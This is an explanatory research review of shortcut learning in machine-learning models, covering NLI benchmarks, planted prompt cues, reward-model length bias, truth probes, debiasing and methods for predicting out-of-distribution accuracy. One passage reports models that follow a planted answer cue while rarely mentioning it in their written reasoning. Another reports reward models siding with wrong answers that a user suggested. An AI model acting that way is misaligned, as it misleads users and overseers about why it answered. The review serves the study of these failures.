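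Bell and colleagues argue that such benchmarks disagree partly because they measure different things. For each one they calculated

$$K=\log\frac{P(\text{worst group's labels}\mid\text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{worst group's labels}\mid\text{ordinary model})}.$$

The reweighted model is the same network, trained with more weight on examples from small groups to discourage it from using the shortcut. A high $K$ means that reweighting greatly improves results on the worst group, so the shortcut was a large part of the difficulty. $K$ was 1.32 for Waterbirds and 2.39 for CelebA but −0.47 for NICO++, where reweighting made the predictions worse. This makes the disagreement between Waterbirds and NICO++ less surprising, because NICO++ is difficult mainly for reasons other than the shortcut.

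Bell and colleagues expected benchmarks with similar values of $K$ to rank methods similarly, and this held for Waterbirds, CelebA and several others. It did not hold for MNLI, which some researchers have adopted as a shortcut benchmark although its creators had a different purpose. This is weak evidence against MNLI because $K$ depends on the network. Bell and colleagues used BERT for text and ResNet-50 for images, so the text and image values are not directly comparable.

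They advise calculating $K$ for one's own data and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest value. They tested this on eight datasets against the usual practice of choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks. Worst-group accuracy rose by 0.2 to 2.2 points on six datasets and fell by 0.9 and 3.6 points on the other two. Matching the benchmark to the problem seems to help a little, but it requires knowing the shortcut and labelling which examples have it.

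### What "stable reliance" can mean

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's tendency to follow familiar patterns carries over from one dataset to another. They gave language models a series of reviews with the labels reversed, so that praise was "negative" and criticism "positive", then asked them to label a new review. A model that has picked up the reversal labels a favourable review "negative", while one that falls back on the pattern it memorised in pretraining labels it "positive". They repeated the test on many checkpoints from each model's pretraining.

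Across checkpoints, accuracy on SST-2 and IMDB had a correlation of only 0.43, even though both are sets of film reviews. The correlation was near zero between sentiment and topic classification, and strong between paraphrased versions of the same dataset. It was generally higher for larger models. Wen and colleagues suggest that SST-2 and IMDB differ in their surface cues, because IMDB reviews are much longer and contain more emotional words that lead the model back to the usual labels. Paraphrases keep those cues nearly the same.

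A model can therefore rely on a pattern consistently across rewordings but to a different extent in another dataset for the same task. A claim that a model relies on word overlap is incomplete without a description of the examples it applies to.

For question answering, the most direct test of stability would be to split TriviaQA, NaturalQuestions and the other sets by the same shortcuts, then check whether ranking the models by relative drop gives the same order on every set. Štefánik and colleagues measured every drop on SQuAD, so their correlations compare accuracy on other datasets with reliance measured on SQuAD. A low $\tau$ could mean that the other test set fails to detect reliance, or that the models' reliance differs there. Splitting each test set would help to tell these apart, although the two groups of questions could still differ in difficulty. Counterfactual tests avoid that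 problem by changing the feature within a single example.

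## Do large pretrained models still depend on heuristics that can fail or reverse?

Researchers could search the training data behind Colored MNIST, MNLI and SQuAD and count what was in it. Large language models are pretrained on a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, that their developers rarely publish. Outsiders therefore can't hold out a sample from the same source, and the text may already include public benchmarks. This makes it unclear whether a high score on such a benchmark measures ID or OOD accuracy.

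A large model may pick up a heuristic in pretraining, in fine-tuning on a narrower dataset, or from examples in its prompt (the text it receives as input). Researchers can measure reliance the same way in all three cases. Fine-tuning data and prompt examples have a small, known distribution that researchers can match or reverse in a test, and much of the clearest evidence comes from these two cases.

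### Word overlap after HANS

Small models fine-tuned on MNLI still fail on HANS much as they did in 2019. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT-base scored 84.6% on MNLI, 52.4% on HANS and 9.5% on the HANS pairs that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic. A method that searches for shortcuts and trains the model to depend less on them raised accuracy on those pairs to 54.3%, though results varied widely between runs. It also lowered MNLI accuracy by 0.9 points.

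*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) tested a fine-tuned model that answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS pairs. Only half of the pairs are entailed, so it got at least 89% of the non-entailed ones wrong. After training on each sentence's text together with a graph of who does what to whom, the model answered "non-entailment" on about 87% of the pairs, so it got at least 73% of the entailed ones wrong. The easy and hard groups switched between the two versions of the model. As with WNLI, a change in the overall tendency to answer "entailment" is enough to explain this.

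The strongest current language models very probably handle sentences as simple as those in HANS, but published scores for them are scarce. The large OPT and OLMo2 models had only modest HANS scores, so size alone does not guarantee success. Word overlap also seems to help large models on harder material. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that large models usually did better on inference pairs containing metaphors than on paraphrased versions with less overlap. Paraphrasing may make the inference itself harder, so this is weaker evidence that models rely on overlap than a failure on HANS would be.

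### Cues in the prompt

Examples in a prompt can also supply a heuristic. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt opens with several multiple-choice questions, each with a small black square beside the correct option. In the final question, the square is beside a wrong option, so the correlation between the square and the correct answer reverses within a single prompt.

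The five examples give good evidence that the square marks the right answer. Each has four options, so a randomly placed square would mark the right one all five times with a probability of $(1/4)^5$, or about 0.1%. It is therefore sound for a model to infer a link between the square and the answer. The model errs on the final question by giving the square more weight than its other information about the answer.

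Models that switch to the marked option rarely mention the square. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned the cue only 3% of the time, and no other model without extended reasoning mentioned it more often. Three reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, mentioned it 17% to 35% of the time. One of these wrote that its analysis suggested A but the format pointed to C, and it chose C.

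How often a cue sways a model depends heavily on the kind of cue. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) tested four kinds, including a user's suggestion ("I think the answer is X"), a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, and the same question shown earlier with a wrong label. Models that had undergone post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, followed the cues at rates from 4% to 98%. The paper traces this behavior to a mechanism that already exists after pretraining and that post-training only tunes.

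The apparent source of a cue matters too. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) tested three models on 8,627 questions, with and without misleading cues. R1-14B's accuracy fell from 47% to 20% when the prompt contained fabricated evidence for a wrong answer, and to 13% when the prompt only named a wrong answer. With GPT-5.4, naming an answer raised that answer's probability by 71 points if the prompt attributed it to an authority, by 53 points if the source was neutral, and by only 4 points if the source was a patient. Giving an authority more weight than a patient is usually sensible, but this heuristic fails when the authority is wrong.

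Reasoning models can also be misled by phrases that only look like signs of careful thought, such as "wait". In *Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (2025), such phrases lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 from 79% to 65% on tasks where it had to choose the better of two responses. Reasoning models were less robust on average than other language models. The wrong option always came second, so the experiment can't show whether the phrases would mislead models as much if it came first.

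Early studies found that larger models followed planted cues more than smaller ones did. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) found this in classification and in extracting information from text. It also found that a cue could work even if it appeared only once in the prompt examples. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey, reached the same conclusion about larger models from numerous studies. The survey also mentions a fairly innocent explanation, that larger models are better at learning any new link between inputs and labels from examples.

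That explanation makes the trend hard to interpret. When Wen and colleagues gave models film reviews with reversed labels, the models had to follow the examples instead of the familiar pattern to answer correctly. In the black-square test, following the examples leads to the wrong answer. A model that always followed its examples would do perfectly on the first test and fail the second, so a stronger tendency to follow prompts does not necessarily mean stronger reliance on heuristics. The models in these studies are also from 2024 or earlier.

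### Misleading details in pictures

Nobody can look up which details went with which answers in the pretraining data of a vision-language model. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore worked backwards from mistakes:

1. They collected 11,225 questions about images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, out of 55,911.
2. GPT-4o and then human annotators picked out 194 errors that a misleading detail seemed to explain. For example, a model may say that someone is skiing when the person is only walking with ski poles.
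3. For each error, an image generator made ten pictures with the detail and ten without it, all with the same correct answer.
4. They kept a question if at least one of three models did at least 30 points worse on the pictures with the detail. This left 124 questions.

The last step can let some questions through by luck. A model that got 70% of both sets right regardless of the detail would show a 30-point gap about 11% of the time, and the chance that at least one of three independent models would show one is about 30%. Since 64% of the questions passed, luck can't account for most of them.

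All 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing on the 124 original images, and the best reached 37.9%. They scored 64% to 85% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. GPT-4o's score of 15.3% is weak evidence because the researchers chose the images from its mistakes. The other models' scores are better evidence, although similar models may share mistakes for reasons unrelated to the detail. Vision-language models had not shown the inverse trend on the images that OODSelect selected, but those images came from the failures of other kinds of model.

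Next, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on some of the misleading details and tested them on details they had not trained on:

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 11B, new misleading details | Llama 3.2 11B, ordinary questions | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, new misleading details | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original misleading images | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
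| Generated misleading images | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated misleading images and ordinary images | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of ignoring the dominant detail, and that accuracy on ordinary questions fell because the models had been using such details to answer them. But the obvious answer is wrong in every misleading training image, so a model could instead learn the opposite heuristic and reject whatever answer the most striking object suggests. This would help on new misleading images and hurt on ordinary ones. The results fit both explanations, but Qwen's gain from the original images, with no loss on ordinary questions, favours the first.

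A warning in the prompt also helped. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features before answering, its accuracy on the original images rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 80.5% to 78.6%. Asking it to reason step by step without the warning raised accuracy on the original images to 25.0%. GPT-4o could evidently see enough to answer some of these questions, but its usual way of answering didn't use that information.

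### Reward models and length

Developers use reward models to train assistants. A reward model gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and learns from pairs in which people preferred one response. The probability it assigns to the preference is

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

with $\sigma$ the same function as in the NLI illustration. In open preference datasets, people chose the longer response 56% to 63% of the time, according to figures quoted by Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*. Length is thus a weak but real cue in the training data.

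Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench*, a test that reverses this cue in some comparisons. They wrote each right and wrong response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. A reward model then compares the two when the right response has the richer style, when the styles match, and when the wrong response has the richer style. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

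| Reward model | Right answer has richer style | Same style | Wrong answer has richer style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training data | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
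| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B, largest dataset | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The first model had the best overall score of the nearly 40 that Liu and colleagues tested, but when the wrong answer had the richer style, it scored 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. On the probit scale, a favourable style adds 0.56 to the model's score and an unfavourable one subtracts 0.75, so a roughly constant preference for rich style explains both the high score and the low ones. The model kept this preference when the correlation between style and correctness reversed.

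To weaken this reliance in the Gemma model, Wang and colleagues estimated how each training pair affected performance on the three kinds of comparison, then reweighted the pairs and retrained the model. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points where style had misled the model and fell by 14.0 where it had helped, so the overall score barely changed. They used RM-Bench to set the weights, so the gain on that benchmark may overstate the improvement elsewhere. On a separate benchmark, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

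The original Gemma model, though more biased, would score higher than the reweighted one on ordinary held-out data. If the richer response is correct in 60% of held-out pairs, and the pairs otherwise resemble RM-Bench, the original would score $0.6\times87.6+0.4\times42.4=69.5\%$ and the reweighted model 66.8%.

The newer Skywork models come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which selected 26 million preference pairs using a combination of human and automated checks. The best model, which has almost closed the gap, also trained on discarded pairs with the preferred and rejected responses swapped.

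*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including three from this new series, on school mathematics. It compared an incorrect solution with a correct one of about 170 words, and then with the same correct solution padded to about 480 words. An older model preferred the padded solutions. Several newer ones, whose developers had trained them to avoid favouring length, overcorrected and often preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one. A reader might reasonably mark down a correct solution for padding, but should still rate it above a wrong one.

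The direction of reliance therefore differs between reward models with different training, and it may also differ between contexts for a single model. The new Skywork model based on Llama penalised padding in mathematics, but across the varied responses of another benchmark, its scores had a rank correlation of +0.27 with length. This is only weak evidence that the model uses length in opposite directions in different settings, because the longer responses in that benchmark may be better.

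Fein and colleagues found other biases in the same models. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the reward model otherwise judged correctly, the five models favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

### Probes that read the opposite of truth

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes to recognise true statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were nearly perfect on held-out statements of this kind. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", their AUROC was close to 0, which means they ranked almost every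 false statement above almost every true one.

A simplified formula shows how this happens. Let $t$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $n$ be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the probe's score is

$$s=t\,(g+nq),$$

where $g$ is the strength of a general truth signal and $q$ that of a signal whose meaning depends on negation, such as whether the city and country belong together. On plain statements the two signals add up, and held-out accuracy can't separate them. On negated statements the score is $t(g-q)$, which has the wrong sign whenever $q$ is larger than $g$.

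Poulis and colleagues found that in layer 7, the negation-dependent signal explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general signal about 10%. The two were equal by layer 12, and the general signal dominated in the middle layers, where probes trained on plain statements also worked on negated ones. The failure in early layers is therefore a failure of the probe, and it is little evidence about whether the whole model understands negation. The researchers tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

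Some of a probe's success may come from the wording alone. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on words and letter sequences, without any language model, and compared them with published probes for two sizes of Llama 2:

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Probe, 13 billion parameters | Probe, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" statements | "Smaller than" statements | 0% | 7% | 55% |
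| Plain city statements | Negated city statements | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |

The wording classifier scored 99% on held-out "larger than" statements but got every "smaller than" statement wrong. It had probably learned that statements beginning with a big number tend to be true. The larger model's probe did much better on the first transfer and much worse on the second, so size has no consistent effect here. Training on both kinds of comparison removed the problem. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) similarly found that probes generalise better after training on statements and their opposites.

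Probes can also fail without reversing. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports that a probe trained on a single question-answering dataset scored close to 50% on eight others.

### Does scale remove heuristics or replace them?

Reward models give the best evidence that heuristics fade with scale. Among Qwen3 models trained on the same data, the gap between scores when style favoured the right answer and when it favoured the wrong one fell from 35.5 points for the smallest model to 21.8 for the largest. But the data mattered more than size. When style favoured the wrong answer, an earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scored 42.1%, while the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on the newer data scored 54.8%. Developers knew about this bias and selected data to reduce it, so larger models may not improve in the same way on cues nobody has looked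 for.

The reward models that went from favouring length to penalising it fit the view that new heuristics replace old ones. But "replace" is too strong for the other biases. Researchers had documented reward models' biases against hedging and towards agreement with users before the current models existed, and the biases that Fein and colleagues first reported may be just as old.

The way researchers find failures also limits how well a new test can measure models' overall reliance on heuristics. SpuriVerse started from one model's errors, and a similar search would find failures in any imperfect model, even if they were rare in ordinary use. A fair comparison between generations of models would need a fixed list of cues, chosen before the newer models were trained, and an estimate of how often each cue misleads models in practice.

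## What checks can show reliance that in-distribution accuracy misses?

An evaluator can start looking for heuristics before training the main model, by measuring how accurate a simpler model is without doing the task. A partial-input baseline is trained and tested on only part of each example, such as the hypothesis without its premise. Nobody can tell whether a premise implies a hypothesis without reading the premise, so accuracy well above guessing must come from patterns in how people wrote the hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues, for example, trained a hypothesis-only classifier on MNLI.

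A high score from such a baseline shows that a model could get that many examples right by using the patterns in the dataset, but not whether a model that reads both sentences does so.

A low score proves less than it seems to. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, added a code word to each sentence of the SNLI pairs. The two code words together give the label:

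| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word appears with all three labels, so a baseline that sees only one sentence learns nothing from its code word. A model that sees both sentences can look up the label from the pair of code words and score 100% without understanding either sentence. Word overlap, a real heuristic, also can't be measured from one sentence alone. Neither a hypothesis-only nor a premise-only baseline could have found the heuristics that HANS tests.

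Feng and colleagues also found this kind of pattern in the unaltered SNLI. Their BERT classifier scored 88.3% on full pairs and 70.1% on hypotheses alone. When they added only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis, it scored 74.6%. The 4.5-point gain equals 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong, which researchers would otherwise have classed as hard. In one of them, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". Similar training pairs describe children smiling at a camera, and the model correctly answered "contradiction". That is a reasonable guess about photographs, but the model's input did not include what the boy was doing.

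Filtering a dataset with such baselines has the same weakness. SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset, uses wrong answers selected to fool a set of partial-input and other simple classifiers. BERT, which uses the full input, later solved it easily.

### Screening a trained model for cues

*UNMASK* describes a procedure for finding which cues a trained classifier uses. GPT-4o read unlabelled MNLI training pairs and proposed 625 surface patterns, each with a line of code that checks for it. The researchers removed duplicates, faulty code and patterns with no reliable link to a label, then kept the top ten. Three measure word overlap, which is associated with entailment. Six involve negation or words such as "always", which are associated with contradiction. The last is a hypothesis much longer than its premise, which is associated with neutral.

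A screening test then looks at examples where the cue is present but its usual label is wrong. If the model relies on the cue, it should give that label more often there than on examples without the cue. Suppose the cue is a negation in the hypothesis. Here are invented results for 2,000 pairs whose true label is entailment or neutral:

| | Pairs | Model answers "contradiction" | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
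| Negation present | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| Negation absent | 1,600 | 96 | 6% |

A two-proportion test compares the 9-point difference with the differences that chance would produce if both groups had the same underlying rate. The overall rate is 156 out of 2,000, or 7.8%, so

$$z=\frac{0.15-0.06}{\sqrt{0.078\times0.922\times\left(\frac{1}{400}+\frac{1}{1600}\right)}}=\frac{0.09}{0.015}=6.0.$$

*UNMASK* uses a 1% significance level, which requires a $z$ of at least 2.33. The same two rates in groups of 20 and 100 pairs would give a $z$ of 1.4, so the cue would fail the test.

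This test, like the relative-drop measure for question answering, compares different examples, which may differ in more than the cue. It can also miss a cue because *UNMASK* runs it on training examples, and a model that has fitted those closely makes few mistakes on them, whether or not the cue is present. Held-out examples would be better where there are enough of them. In the MNLI experiment, all ten cues passed the test for both BERT and RoBERTa, so it ruled none out.

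### Editing the cue

To find out whether the cue itself matters, the researchers changed it within a single pair. GPT-4o rewrote each pair to remove the cue but keep the correct label. The line of code confirmed that the cue was gone, and a second language model checked the label. For each rewritten pair, they measured

$$\Delta p = p(\text{cue's label}\mid\text{edited pair})-p(\text{cue's label}\mid\text{original pair}),$$

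which is the reliance $r(x)$ defined at the start with its sign reversed. They counted a cue as confirmed if the average fell by more than 3 points and the fall was significant at the 1% level. Repeating the test with three training seeds gave the same verdicts. Nine cues passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Four of the ten show the range of results:

| Cue | Usual label | Edited pairs | Average change | Confirmed for |
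|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 106 | −15.0 points | Both models |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 421 | −7.9 points | Both models |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 78 | −6.8 points | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 27 | −7.4 points | Neither |

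The last of the ten cues has the strongest correlation with its label. *UNMASK* treats this cue's failure on the test as a sign that models can ignore a strong correlation in their training data, but the evidence for this is weak. The average change is about as large as for ordinary negation, which passed with 421 pairs. The last cue had only 27 pairs, which gave the test a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. It is therefore still unknown whether these models use the cue.

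A confirmed cue can mislead too, because an edit may also change the right answer. A reviewer who checked 50 of the NLI edits found five where the label was doubtful, for instance because "rarely" had replaced "never" and weakened the contradiction. If a tenth of the edits changed the right answer and the model responded fully each time, the average would fall by up to 10 points without any reliance on the cue. That is more than the change for most of the contradiction cues. For the BERT-only cue in the table, though, RoBERTa serves as a control. A change in the right answer should have affected both models, but RoBERTa's probability of "contradiction" barely changed on the same edited pairs.

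When an example had several cues, GPT-4o removed them together, so the measured change is at most an upper limit on each cue's contribution. On CivilComments, the dataset of toxic and harmless online comments, removing interjections along with other cues lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24 points, but removing interjections alone had no significant effect. The largest change on this dataset, 67 points, came from removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are arguably a legitimate cue for toxicity, so even when an edit shows that a model uses a feature, people still have to decide whether it should.

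Results on film reviews show that the editing method doesn't find reliance on every predictive cue. Words such as "excellent" strongly predict a positive label, but BERT's predictions changed by less than 1 point on average when an edit replaced them and kept the sentiment. None of the 13 cues that the researchers could test met the criterion for reliance. However, the method misses any cue that can't be expressed as a short program, such as a topic or writing style.

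### Validation on rare groups

If the evaluator already knows the cue, the obvious check is to measure accuracy on held-out examples that contradict it, but there may be hardly any. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained image classifiers under conditions meant to resemble medical research, with little data and a strong misleading cue. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images. When the cue matched the label 98% of the time in these datasets, each of the two contradicting groups had eight training images and two validation images.

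On Camelyon17, with the hospital as the cue, the selected model scored 99.0% on the validation images and 55.3% on a test set with equal numbers from each group. Averaging accuracy over the four groups, a check that should expose this gap, gave 75.0% on the validation images, still about 20 points too high. The two small groups had only two validation images each, and the model got both wrong in one group and both right in the other. On the test set, it scored 9.2% on its worst group. If it scored close to 100% on the two large groups at test, as it had in validation, its test accuracy on the small group with the perfect validation score was about 12%.

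Two images are too few to tell a good model from a lucky one. A model that guesses each label by coin flip gets both right a quarter of the time. Among 20 such independent models, about five would get both right, and the chance that at least one would is 99.7%. A model that is right 90% of the time would miss at least one image in 19% of cases, and would then rank below the guessers that got both right.

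| Images in the group | Chance that a coin-flipping model gets all of them right | Expected number among 20 such models | Chance that a 90% accurate model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 5 | 81% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.6 | 59% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 35% |

In practice the 20 candidates are often versions of one model with different settings, so they tend to be lucky or unlucky together, but the expected number of lucky ones stays the same. Measuring a group's accuracy to within 10 points with 95% confidence can take about 100 images.

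Delzer and Bender saw the effect when they tuned methods for removing a cue. One method erases the cue's direction from the network's internal representation at a chosen layer. On celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was gender, validation scores were highest when they erased it after the first layer, but test accuracy was highest when they erased it after the sixth. On synthetic images of coloured squares, choosing the layer by validation score gave the right one. Two examples can represent a group of near-identical squares fairly well, but photographs of blond men vary too much for two to represent the group.

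The check also requires knowing which group each image belongs to. Delzer and Bender tried to infer the groups with a tool that clusters images by which parts of each image influenced the model. For smiling faces with a watermark as the cue, the tool assigned 30 images to a group that had ten members, and only 20% of those 30 belonged there. On one version of Camelyon17, it grouped images with a black bar across them instead of separating the hospitals.

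### Predicting accuracy on new data from a few labels

Evaluators may have time to label only a few examples from a new data source. Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, tested whether ten examples are enough to rank models that do about equally well in-distribution. They tried the simplest method, comparing accuracy on the ten, and also feature attributions, which score how much each word contributed to a model's answer. If a model follows the subsequence heuristic, for example, the words that both sentences share should contribute most to its answer.

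The table gives the share of model pairs that each method ranked correctly, averaged over hundreds of random samples of ten examples. The PAWS task here is to decide whether two sentences with rearranged words are paraphrases.

| Method | PAWS | HANS, subsequence | HANS, constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the ten examples | 88.7% | 90.6% | 81.6% |
| Best attribution score | 91.4% | 91.3% | 87.1% |
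| Model's confidence in its answers | 9.2% | 40.4% | 52.8% |

Adding attributions to plain accuracy helps a little, but the table overstates the benefit because an evaluator wouldn't know in advance which attribution score would work best. The successful scores also relied on knowing the heuristic. For the constituent heuristic, the score came from attributions to words such as "unless", which determine whether the implication holds.

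Most of these models shared an architecture and differed in how much OOD data Singhal and colleagues had added to their training. When the researchers compared RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa, the same attribution score could rank one pair of models correctly in every sample and another pair in none. The scores reflected real differences between the networks, but these were often unrelated to which one was more accurate.

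Ten examples did so well partly because so many examples in HANS and PAWS contradict the overlap heuristic. Ten random pairs from MNLI would have less than a 1% chance of including one that does.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

The 9.2% for confidence on PAWS means that the more confident model was usually the less accurate one. This is a problem for methods that predict OOD accuracy without labels, because many of them use confidence. One common method picks a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out ID examples above it equals the model's ID accuracy. It then predicts that accuracy on the new data will equal the share of new examples above that threshold.

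In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten such methods on 29 OOD datasets, using 1,444 trained models. They measured how well each method's scores ranked the models by their true accuracy. The table gives rank correlations for CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and similar damage, and for three datasets with a strong misleading cue. The test data for those three contain only a group for which the cue is misleading, such as waterbirds on land.

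| Test data | Average of ten methods | Confidence threshold | Agreement between models | Mix of predicted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged CIFAR-10 images | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Waterbirds | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.96 |
| CelebA (blond men) | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.92 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays of ill women) | −0.25 | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 |

Yu and colleagues suggest overconfidence as the cause, and Colored MNIST shows how this would work. A model that uses only colour is 85% confident on every image, in training and at test, so its confidence predicts 85% accuracy on test images where it scores 10%. Comparing models doesn't help either, because two models that both use colour agree even when they are wrong. An evaluator could notice a change from the unlabelled test images, because colour and shape point to the same label in 67.5% of the training images but only 30% of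 the test images. The evaluator would still need labels to tell whether colour or shape had become unreliable.

The large negative values in the last column probably have another cause. This method compares the mix of labels a model predicts on the new data with the mix of true labels in the validation data, and treats a large difference as a sign of low accuracy. If every test image shows a waterbird but most validation images show landbirds, a perfect model predicts only "waterbird" and gets a low accuracy estimate. The method then ranks the best models last because the test set has only one label, whatever cue the models use.

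To separate the two causes, Yu and colleagues tested five methods that don't need a variety of labels on single classes of PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches with no comparably strong cue. The average correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79 for every class. For the same five methods, the published correlations average 0.29 on Waterbirds, 0.28 on CelebA and −0.50 on CheXpert. A single label therefore can't explain why these five methods failed on those datasets. The misleading cue is the likelier reason, but the comparison doesn't prove it because PACS also differs from the other datasets in other ways.

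### Does removing a known heuristic restore trust?

Debiasing, or training a model to stop using a heuristic that the checks have found, can go wrong when a dataset has more than one shortcut. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built a set of car images in which both the background and a nearby object predicted the type of car. Methods that reduced reliance on one cue tended to increase reliance on the other.

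Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, found the same thing in language. They made six tasks with two planted cues each, and debiased BERT against one while leaving the other hidden from the method. They measured how often the model's answer matched the label that each cue suggests, where 0.5 means the cue has no influence. These are the results of reweighting, which gives less weight to training examples that the targeted cue can solve:

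| Task | Targeted cue | Hidden cue | Accuracy with neither cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which first number is larger | 0.99 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.59 | 94.5% → 94.0% |
| Which sum is larger | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.61 → 0.90 | 83.0% → 80.1% |
| Divisibility of sums | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.69 → 1.00 | 49.9% → 49.9% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.75 → 1.00 | 67.6% → 67.1% |
| "And" and "or" | 0.85 → 0.49 | 0.64 → 0.90 | 100% → 99.7% |
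| Ambiguous pronouns | 0.92 → 0.47 | 0.73 → 1.00 | 50.2% → 51.1% |

After debiasing, the model switched from the targeted cue to the hidden one, and its accuracy without either cue hardly changed. A test for the targeted cue alone would suggest that debiasing had worked perfectly. Reweighting makes this switch likely because the examples that keep their weight are those where the targeted cue doesn't help, and the hidden cue still works on many of them. On the "and" and "or" task, the model's answers followed the hidden cue 90% of the time when it was present, even though the model could do the task almost perfectly without cues.

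Confidence regularisation, which makes the model less sure on examples that the targeted cue can solve, was an exception. It slightly reduced reliance on the hidden cue in three of the six tasks, but didn't raise accuracy without cues in any of them. Even when Ravichander and colleagues left out the hidden cue, so that debiasing removed the only planted shortcut, accuracy on ambiguous pronouns stayed close to 50% because BERT still hadn't learned to solve that task. On the easiest number task, where BERT could learn the real rule, reweighting raised accuracy from 87% to 96%.

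Researchers planted the cues in these small artificial datasets, so the results show that debiasing can shift reliance but not how often it does in practice. To deal with several cues at once, Li, Evtimov and colleagues proposed training a separate final layer for each kind of shortcut and combining the layers. This reduced reliance on several shortcuts without increasing reliance on others, but it requires a list of the shortcuts.

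*UNMASK* produces such a list automatically. Training on groups defined by all the confirmed cues raised BERT's overall HANS accuracy by 12.6 points. HANS tests only word-overlap cues, which were on the list, so the gain doesn't show whether reliance on unlisted cues changed. On CivilComments, the automatic cues included six of the eight hand-labelled identities, but not "male" or "female". Worst-group accuracy still rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% published for the same kind of training with hand-labelled groups.

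Another method doesn't need a list of cues. It alters each image until the model's answer changes, and an expert then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. Altering one image in several ways can expose several cues, including ones nobody suspected. In experiments by Delzer and Bender, this method gave the highest average accuracy across groups on six of nine datasets, with a model trained on balanced data standing in for the expert. On one version of Camelyon17, however, it left the average unchanged and lowered accuracy on the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%. They corrected for only one known cue in each dataset, so their experiments don't test whether the method shifts the model's reliance to another cue.
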